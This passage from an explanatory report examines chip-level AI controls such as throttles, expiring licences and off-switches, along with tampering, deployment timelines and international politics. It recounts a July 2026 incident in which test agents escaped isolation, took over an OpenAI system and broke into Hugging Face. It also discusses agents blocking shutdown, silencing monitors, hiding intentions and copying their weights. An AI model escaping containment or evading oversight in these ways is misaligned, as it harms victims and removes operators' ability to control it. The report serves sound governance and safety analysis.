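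The results differ sharply between reading a prompt and generating text. A model reads all the tokens of a prompt together, so the chip can fetch a block of data once and use it many times if the cache has room to keep it. A smaller cache therefore slows reading. When the model generates text, it produces one token at a time for each user. A slower cache slows this step because the chip has to go through the weights again for every token and has little arithmetic to do while it waits for them.

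| Restriction, at its most severe | Speed lost when reading a prompt | Speed lost when generating text | Added one-bit storage circuits | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache reduced to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | 80,000 cycles (57 microseconds) |
| L2 cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No comparable figure |
| L2 cache sends responses at one-eighth of the rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles (4 to 5 microseconds) |
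| Cores access one-eighth as many banks of shared memory at once | 63% | 17% | None | 5,000 cycles (4 microseconds) |

A chip that loses 80 per cent of its speed takes five times as long to do the same work. The added circuits are negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Each control changes its setting within one clock cycle, and the settling time is how long the model's speed then takes to level out. Shrinking the cache has the longest settling time because old data stays in the closed part until new data replaces it. The paper converts this time of 80,000 cycles into about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed it is 57 microseconds, about a thousandth as long. The paper could not show a settling time for the slower cache in the same way because the delays pile up at the end of each computation.

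None of the four restrictions slows both reading and writing severely, so an effective throttle would have to combine at least two. The best combination depends on how many tokens the chip handles at once. Slowing the cache's responses works well at 128 tokens, but the other restrictions become more effective somewhere between 512 and 1,024. An operator might therefore weaken a badly chosen throttle by grouping more requests together. The researchers think software could recover little of the lost speed because the programs they simulated already adapt to the available resources.

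They also tested six ordinary programs, including scientific and graphics software. The memory restrictions slowed these far less than they slowed the language models, except for a physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores slowed nearly everything. Restricting memory can therefore slow a language model with much less effect on a scientific program sharing the chip, but it can't slow a dangerous language model without also slowing a harmless one, because both use memory in the same way.

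All these figures come from simulation. The researchers estimated the effect on DeepSeek-V3 and two other models by adding up the running times of each model's main operations. They expect similar results on newer chips but did not simulate any. They studied only inference, not training.

The design also assumes that no adversary can alter the chip's circuits, even an AI agent that controls all the software on the host computer or a human attacker who has physical possession of the chip. No software can access the throttle, so an agent that notices it has become slower cannot undo the change.

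The researchers leave it to others to detect when a model is dangerous. They mention two possible triggers. A circuit on the chip could classify the model's behaviour, but this would require great advances in understanding what happens inside models. Alternatively, a trusted outside authority could send a signed command, though an AI system or a human accomplice might try to block it.

### The Hugging Face incident

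An incident in July 2026 showed how long the decision to act can take. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. The models worked as agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them with their tests.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of a connected group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. The dates below come from that report, except the date of OpenAI's enquiry, 16 July. That date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which the programmer Simon Willison compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

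| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal system, and switches that system off |
| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
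| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI asks whether it is among the victims |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible and begins to contain them |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in, and seven from its end, to connect the attack to its own agents. Seven days is about ten billion times the 57 microseconds that the slowest measured throttle takes to settle. A faster switch would have made no difference, because nobody knew there was a reason to use one.

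OpenAI didn't need special hardware to stop its own test, either, because it could have used an ordinary command on any of those days. The best argument for a hardware switch in this case is that the agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, as Willison reports. An agent with that control might block or fake an ordinary shutdown command, but it could not reach a throttle built into the circuits.

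OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack. It excludes the decision of 27 June and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of both.

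### Seven hundred agents at one-fifth speed

Suppose that OpenAI had throttled the chips as a precaution before the attack, and that every agent lost 80 per cent of its speed. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had taken part. Slowed to one-fifth, they would still have done as much work as

700 × 1/5 = 140

agents at full speed. That is a smaller attack force, but hardly a harmless one.

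By Willison's account, the agents went from a foothold on one machine to control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. At one-fifth speed, this would have taken at most 65 hours, and OpenAI would still have found out too late. Even that figure is too high, because agents spend part of their time waiting for other computers to respond, and a throttle on the model's chips doesn't slow those computers. If half of the 13 hours had been waiting time, the slowed attack would have taken 6.5 × 5 + 6.5 = 39 hours.

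The same slowdown would help if somebody raised an alarm early. An alarm in the first hour would have left the defenders up to 64 hours to respond instead of 12. Throttling multiplies the time available to people who have noticed a problem and need to investigate it.

Slowing chips helps much less when the harmful act is short. An agent that has to write 10,000 tokens to do something irreversible needs 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second. At one-fifth speed it needs about 17 minutes, so a person would have to see an alarm, understand it and stop the agent within that time.

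### Knowing when to act

The three mechanisms support the claim, made in reply to the abstraction argument, that a switch does not need to identify the dangerous model. But deciding when to use one depends on information from higher layers, such as the agents' messages, commands and effects on other computers. In July 2026, the whole delay occurred at those higher layers.

Even people who could see this information had trouble interpreting it. On 27 June, an alarm about suspicious network activity came from a test in which OpenAI had asked its models to hack. The same alarm would have been more clearly serious in an accounting department. Staff traced it to the test and saw no need to stop the testing. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

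Software might recognise unsafe behaviour faster than people can. OpenAI claims in its report that the automatic safeguards in its products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had left these safeguards out of the tests to measure what the models could do without them. If the claim is right, a monitor that reads what agents write could send a signed command to the chips within seconds. But the Princeton researchers warn that the path from the alarm to the throttle needs as much protection as the throttle itself. An agent that controls the computer on which the monitor runs could stop it from raising the alarm.

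So the circuits that an agent cannot reach measure only arithmetic and memory traffic, and the monitors that can judge its behaviour run where it might reach them. Running those monitors on separate machines that only receive data would help, but they would still have to recognise the danger, and a model that hides its intentions from its developer may also hide them from a monitor.

### Stopping unless somebody agrees to continue

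A licence that lapses by default seems to avoid this problem only in part. The chip stops when its allowance runs out, even if nobody has detected misbehaviour, but someone still has to withhold the renewal and needs a reason to do so.

If the chips in OpenAI's test had needed a new licence every day, they would have needed about a dozen renewals between 8 July, when the agents reached the internet again, and 20 July. Petrie suggests that most renewals could be automatic, in which case the chips would have kept running. A person approving the renewals would have known no more than the staff who had just allowed the tests to resume.

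Renewal could instead depend on conditions that are easier to check than a model's intentions. A regulator might renew licences only if the owner could account for all its chips and had no unexplained security incident. Under this rule, the regulator could have refused renewal because of the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, even though nobody yet suspected an attack on another company. The decision would have depended on whether the regulator accepted OpenAI's repairs as an explanation, as OpenAI's leaders did without realising how much the agents had been communicating.

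Licences are also slow to stop a chip. If a regulator refuses renewal at a random moment, the chip has on average half of its current allowance left. That is about four days for Petrie's example licence, and would be six hours for a 12-hour licence. The agents in July needed less than 13 hours for the decisive part of their attack.

Shorter licences also have drawbacks. The firmware design must permanently record every licence used, and Petrie estimates that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. With 100 bits, one for each licence, a chip that must last five years could receive a new licence only every 18 days. The security blocks avoid this limit by using random numbers. But a chip with a very short licence stops whenever its owner loses contact with the regulator for a few hours. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much work each licence should allow.

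### False alarms

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even a good monitor would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms and nine true ones a day. If the company stopped its chips at every alarm, it would soon start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

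The Princeton researchers see throttling as an answer to this uncertainty, because a mild suspicion can lead to a mild slowdown. Its main advantage is that a slowed service keeps running, whereas stopping it may lose unsaved work or cut off a hospital. But a strong throttle still loses most of the work that a full stop would. If a person takes ten minutes to check an alarm, a full stop loses ten minutes of work and an 80 per cent throttle loses eight. A gentler throttle loses less work but also restrains a dangerous agent less.

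A chip-level throttle also cannot target a single agent on a shared chip. In the simulations, a chip generated text for 128 requests at once. Slowing the cache to restrain one of them would slow the other 127 as well, unless the operator first used software to move the suspicious agent to its own chip.

If somebody destroyed every copy of the key that signs licences, all the chips that depend on it would stop for good. Petrie therefore wants encrypted backups of the key in several places. He suggests dealing with broken connections by issuing licences that last for days and, in an emergency, carrying them to the data centre on a storage device. Faults in the security blocks could also stop legitimate work.

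*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the possibility that a misaligned AI system could use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems. This would be especially harmful if those systems were helping people monitor the misaligned one.

### Operators who would rather continue

The person best placed to notice a problem usually works for the organisation that loses most by stopping. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, keeping 100,000 chips idle costs $4.8 million a day, not counting delayed products or angry customers. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering the takeover of an internal system. It had reasons to think its repairs were enough, but a company in a race will find such reasons more convincing than an outsider would.

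The pressure to keep a model running grows as people come to depend on AI. A government that uses a model to defend its networks might keep it running despite suspicions about it, because it fears an attack more. An off-switch that only the operator controls helps only if the operator is willing to use it. Requiring a licence from an outside regulator removes the operator's veto over a shutdown, but raises the question of who should hold that power.

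*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists when to press an off-switch among its open research questions. Operators could make the decision depend less on the mood at the time by setting the conditions beforehand, for instance that if any agent is found outside its permitted network, all its copies are stopped immediately. OpenAI could have applied that rule in late May without knowing why the agents sought internet access. Doing so would have interrupted useful research over what then looked like a minor fault, so an operator might hesitate to adopt the rule.

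### Models that run somewhere else

A switch works only on the chips that contain it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on models running on OpenAI's chips, so stopping those chips would have stopped the agents. But it would not have recovered the code they had copied or disabled any program they might have left on another computer.

If a model has copied its weights to other machines, as one did in the self-replication experiments, throttling the original chips would not stop the copy. A licence requirement would stop it only if the new chips also needed a licence, and gaming graphics cards and older data-centre chips probably would not need one.

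*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how widely AI can spread before an off-switch becomes infeasible. For small models with public weights, that point has already passed. For the largest models, whose owners keep the weights secret, an off-switch could still stop every copy if someone used it before the weights were leaked or stolen.

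## Tampering, deployment time and political consent

Even a mechanism aimed at the right threat fails if nobody builds it in time, if the chip's owner can disable it, or if the countries that own the chips refuse to install it. Researchers have designed meters, proofs and off-switches, but most of them do not exist yet.

### What exists today

Ansari rated each of his twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale he adapted from "technology readiness levels", which engineers use to judge how close an invention is to working in practice.

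| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering work but no basic research | Location checks in software, registers of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Operation meters on chips, proof of training, flexHEG reports, off-switches |
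| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that several governments must sign for |

Some mechanisms appear at two readiness levels, depending on the opponent. Ansari considers classifiers that recognise AI training to be deployable now if customers cooperate, but rates them only near-term if customers disguise their work, because nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against evasion.

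Ansari then asked which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, and voluntary industry rules. Domestic regulators can mostly use existing mechanisms. A treaty is the most demanding, and his main finding is that the mechanisms it needs most are also the least mature.

This is true of only part of what a treaty needs. Of the six mechanisms Ansari puts at the core of a treaty, four still require research (on-chip meters, proof of training, flexHEG reports and off-switches). The other two do not, because inspectors can visit data centres now and governments already restrict some chipmaking equipment. A treaty that starts with inspectors, as Scher and colleagues propose, would not have to wait for new chips.

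Ansari based the ratings on literature published between 2022 and 2026. He rated the most advanced publicly documented version of each mechanism and, where sources disagreed, chose the more cautious view. He did not formally consult other experts, and he acknowledges that secret work at chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. At least one rating is already out of date. In April 2026 he rated software location checks as near-term, but according to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May.

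### Three kinds of attacker

The owner of a chip can open it, measure it and experiment on it for months. The H100's security features keep a cloud company's customers isolated from one another, but they were not designed to resist such an owner. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Researchers have repeatedly broken the trusted execution environments in existing processors. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on a forum for cryptocurrency developers, attributes this more to weak demand than to the technology. Customers will give up no more than a few per cent of performance for security, and manufacturers do not claim that the environments stop attackers with physical access. Simpler devices such as bank cards have much stronger protection, which the essay argues engineers can now extend to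 more complex chips. Nobody has demonstrated such protection for the flexHEG or the embedded off-switch, because neither exists yet as a chip that researchers could attack.

How much protection a chip needs against tampering depends on who is attacking, so Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a property that a chip either has or lacks.

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Standard that Ansari proposes |
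|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding costs or reporting duties | Altering software, disguising workloads, exploiting mistakes in licence checks | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-funded groups other than states | Physical attacks on selected chips | Cheating costs more than complying |
| States | Altering chips in specialised laboratories, or corrupting their design or manufacture | Tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

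Existing techniques such as secure boot can in principle stop most tampering that companies would try. Well-funded groups are harder to stop, particularly if the mechanism consists of thousands of tiny security blocks. Ansari thinks that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block leave little room for protection against physical attacks. The blocks could be larger, at least as far as transistor count is concerned, because doubling the size of all 10,000 would raise their share of an H100's transistors only from 0.5 to 1 per cent.

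### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Tamper resistance makes a device hard to alter. Tamper evidence makes an alteration visible afterwards, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle. Ansari's idea of relying on tamper evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material so that a state cannot divert it unnoticed. O'Gara and colleagues go further and want hardware to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

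Evidence of tampering is probably enough to deter most violations, because a state that expects inspectors to find the broken seals risks sanctions or the end of the agreement. But 10,000 chips can perform 10^24 operations in three days, so inspectors who come once a month might find the seals weeks after somebody has trained a forbidden model. If nobody can control that model, the evidence comes too late. Penalties are also a poor deterrent for a government that expects to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

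Ansari replies that even a state could not feasibly alter thousands of chips one by one. If ten laboratory teams each took a week per chip, they would need more than 15 years to alter 8,000 chips, roughly the number that can perform 10^26 operations in a year. Inspection would be fairly easy. If the state owned a million chips and had altered 8,000, a random sample of 375 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip.

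The reply holds only if a dangerous project needs that many chips. Under Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, a project could break the treaty within a year using 80 chips. The ten teams could alter that many in eight weeks, and inspectors would have to examine about 37,000 chips to have the same chance of finding an altered one. Running a stolen model might take even fewer than 80 chips.

Other attacks affect thousands of chips at once. A mistake in the firmware is present in every chip that runs it, so an attacker who finds it may not have to open any of them. Ansari considers supply-chain corruption the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture can end up in an entire production run. The manufacturer can correct firmware with an update, but a flaw in the circuits remains until the owner replaces the chip.

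### Eight years or less

Ansari quotes an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Getting them into enough data centres would take another four years. If the companies start in December 2026, the mechanisms would be developed between June 2028 and December 2030, and would be in enough data centres between June 2032 and December 2034.

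| | Fast development | Slow development |
|---|---|---|
| Development finished | June 2028 | December 2030 |
| Widespread deployment | June 2032 | December 2034 |

Every year of delay makes all four dates a year later. Even by the later dates, security may be incomplete, since Petrie and colleagues expect that early flexHEGs may have to compromise on it.

Whether that is soon enough depends on which forecast of AI progress is right. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months before even the fast development would finish. This is a company's target rather than a forecast, and an automated researcher might not be superintelligent, but it could speed up the development of superintelligence. In July 2026, the forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, four months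 after the earliest date for widespread deployment and two years before the latest.

The slower forecasts leave plenty of time for deployment. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, assuming it arrives this century. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

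If the fast forecasts are right, mechanisms that need new circuits would not be ready when they matter most. Governments would have to rely on inspections, sales records, cloud companies and whatever they can add to existing hardware. Harack and colleagues' plan to monitor data-centre networks would not require redesigning the AI chips, but the five years of serious effort they describe would still last until the end of 2031.

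### The chips people already own

Old chips without the mechanism would still work after new ones were introduced. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip contained the mechanism, the old chips would provide only one-sixteenth of the total after four years. That would help in a race between states, where relative computing power matters. It would help much less if AI became dangerous at a fixed level of capability, because the old chips could still train every model they could train before, and better algorithms would let them train more capable ones.

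The stock is large. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 alone. Approval is not delivery, and the chips were for many different buyers. But if a tenth of them worked together, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in

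10^26 ÷ (90,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.8 × 10^6 seconds,

or 32 days.

Software can reach some of these chips quickly. In December 2025, the broadcaster TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its location software, expected to release it first for Blackwell chips, and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The released version supports Hopper, but TecnoAndroid's list of supported chips does not include Ampere, the A100's generation.

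Such an update cannot add a tamper-resistant enclosure or circuits that the chip lacks. Engineers could put some functions in a replacement network card, which Petrie and Aarne suggest as a starting point for flexHEGs. But someone would have to install the card in each server and prevent the owner from removing it. For old chips whose owners will not cooperate, the remaining options are inspections or a ban on using the chips.

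### When other countries make the chips

A government can require a mechanism in new chips only if it has influence over the companies that make them. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, new Chinese factories and distributed training erode this influence by about 2032, and in his optimistic one by about 2036. Widespread deployment in mid-2032 would barely be in time in the pessimistic scenario, while deployment in late 2034 would be in time only in the optimistic one.

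The experts he cites disagree about how fast the window is closing. Belfield thinks China is "years if not decades away" from making advanced chips independently, while Cheung describes Chinese chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Newer reports suggest China is making progress but has not caught up. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, has brought its next AI chip forward by nine months to early 2027, and that the AI company DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model on Huawei's chips. But an analyst it quotes says Chinese developers still train their models on advanced Nvidia chips.

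Eastland reports that the defence bill meant to include the Chip Security Act will also contain the Match Act. The Match Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking tools to China and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing some of the machines they have already sold there. This could slow Chinese manufacturers, but it also gives them a stronger reason to develop their own tools. In a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari cites, overly strict export controls can backfire in this way, while overly lenient ones encourage evasion.

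Export bans also conflict with hardware mechanisms. By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China, according to its finance chief (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). A meter that Nvidia builds into its next generation of chips will not reach Chinese data centres if Nvidia cannot or will not sell there. It would then be up to China to require an equivalent in Huawei's chips, and the United States would have to trust chips it had no part in making.

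### Backdoors and off-switches

China has already shown how it may react to mechanisms built into foreign chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator as claiming that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The proposals had aroused distrust before any law required such functions.

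Nvidia denied the accusation within days. The journalist Jiahui Huang notes in *Nvidia Reiterates Its Chips Don't Have Back Doors* that the company also published its denial in Chinese. In the statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia also argues that no chip should ever contain an off-switch, because hackers could take it over and because it would create a single point of failure in equipment that people depend on, such as hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but gave the American government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its backdoor undermined users' trust.

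The comparison with Clipper fits a secret backdoor better than a licensing scheme with a published design. A stolen Clipper key would expose private messages, whereas a stolen licensing key would let smuggled chips run without revealing anyone's data. Rules limited to data-centre chips would also exempt many of the machines Nvidia mentions. But a licensing system would still be a single point of failure, because a fault or an attack could stop every chip that relies on it.

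Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, and its position on tracking has shifted. In 2025 it approved of monitoring software "with the user's knowledge and consent". Since November 2026, CBS News reports, it has been requiring such software for some foreign cloud companies, which now give their consent by agreeing to Nvidia's terms. Political pressure helps explain the change. In Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Foster says that support for location checks has grown in Congress because of the scandal over an Nvidia customer in Singapore that is under investigation for smuggling.

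A rival state will not be satisfied by a manufacturer's denial that its chips contain a backdoor, because the state has no practical way to examine every circuit. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* suggests publishing as much of the design as possible, letting several independent laboratories examine random samples, and combining devices from different manufacturers. Sampling works well against a backdoor in every chip, because a laboratory that can recognise the backdoor needs to examine only one, but it is likely to miss a backdoor in a few chips intended for one important customer.

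A rival might also accept a mechanism in return for something it wants. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could let the United States sell chips to more countries, although they expect it to require extremely high confidence before relaxing controls on an adversary. Even negotiating with buyers is politically risky. Khaleej Times reports that when Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the proposed conditions for buying its H200 chips, the disclosure added to complaints in Washington that the government was too accommodating towards China.

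### Surveillance and shared control

Many other countries would also have to accept American control over chips that their companies and public services depend on. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with its members' consent and cannot switch off their reactors. Petrie and colleagues concede that fully automatic enforcement inside the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty. A system that only reports violations would be easier to accept, but it would leave the response to governments, which may disagree or act too slowly.

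Reports can also be abused. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware mechanisms for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activities. Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. The conflict is mild for a signed test score but serious when a company has to prove that its chips did no forbidden work.

Whoever decides which computations to permit could favour their allies. Ansari says that established AI companies might use the rules to keep out competitors, academics and open-source developers, and that authoritarian governments might use them against opponents.

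Shared control is meant to prevent this. In Ansari's version, a large training run starts only after all the required parties have signed for it, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. The number of signatures required matters. Suppose five governments hold keys and every chip needs a new licence each week. If one signature is enough, each government can exempt its own chips. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. Requiring three signatures prevents both, but three governments could then combine against the other two.

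The five would still have to agree on who belongs to the group and what happens when a member does not answer. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. The mechanism would also affect only chips that contain it, so a member with its own chip factories could secretly make chips without it.

### False confidence

A weak mechanism can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose intelligence services would detect half of all secret training runs, and a new chip mechanism would independently detect 30 per cent. Together they would miss 35 per cent (0.5 × 0.7) and detect 65 per cent. If the government then cut back its intelligence work because it believed the chips were secure, and the services detected only 20 per cent, the two together would detect 44 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). The government would be less safe than it was without the mechanism, and more willing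 to keep to an agreement that its rival was breaking.

Ansari worries that such confidence would also delay better mechanisms. He advises governments to pay for research on mechanisms that are still in development, and not to pass laws that assume they already exist. He also warns that waiting for a perfect treaty would leave a dangerous gap while AI is advancing fastest. He proposes starting with domestic rules that use existing tools, then adding agreements between states as the technology matures. Governments could limit false confidence by having independent teams attack each mechanism before relying on it, and by publishing which kinds of attacker it withstood. A location check that stops smugglers may be good enough for export controls long before it is good enough for a treaty with a state that can alter its own chips.
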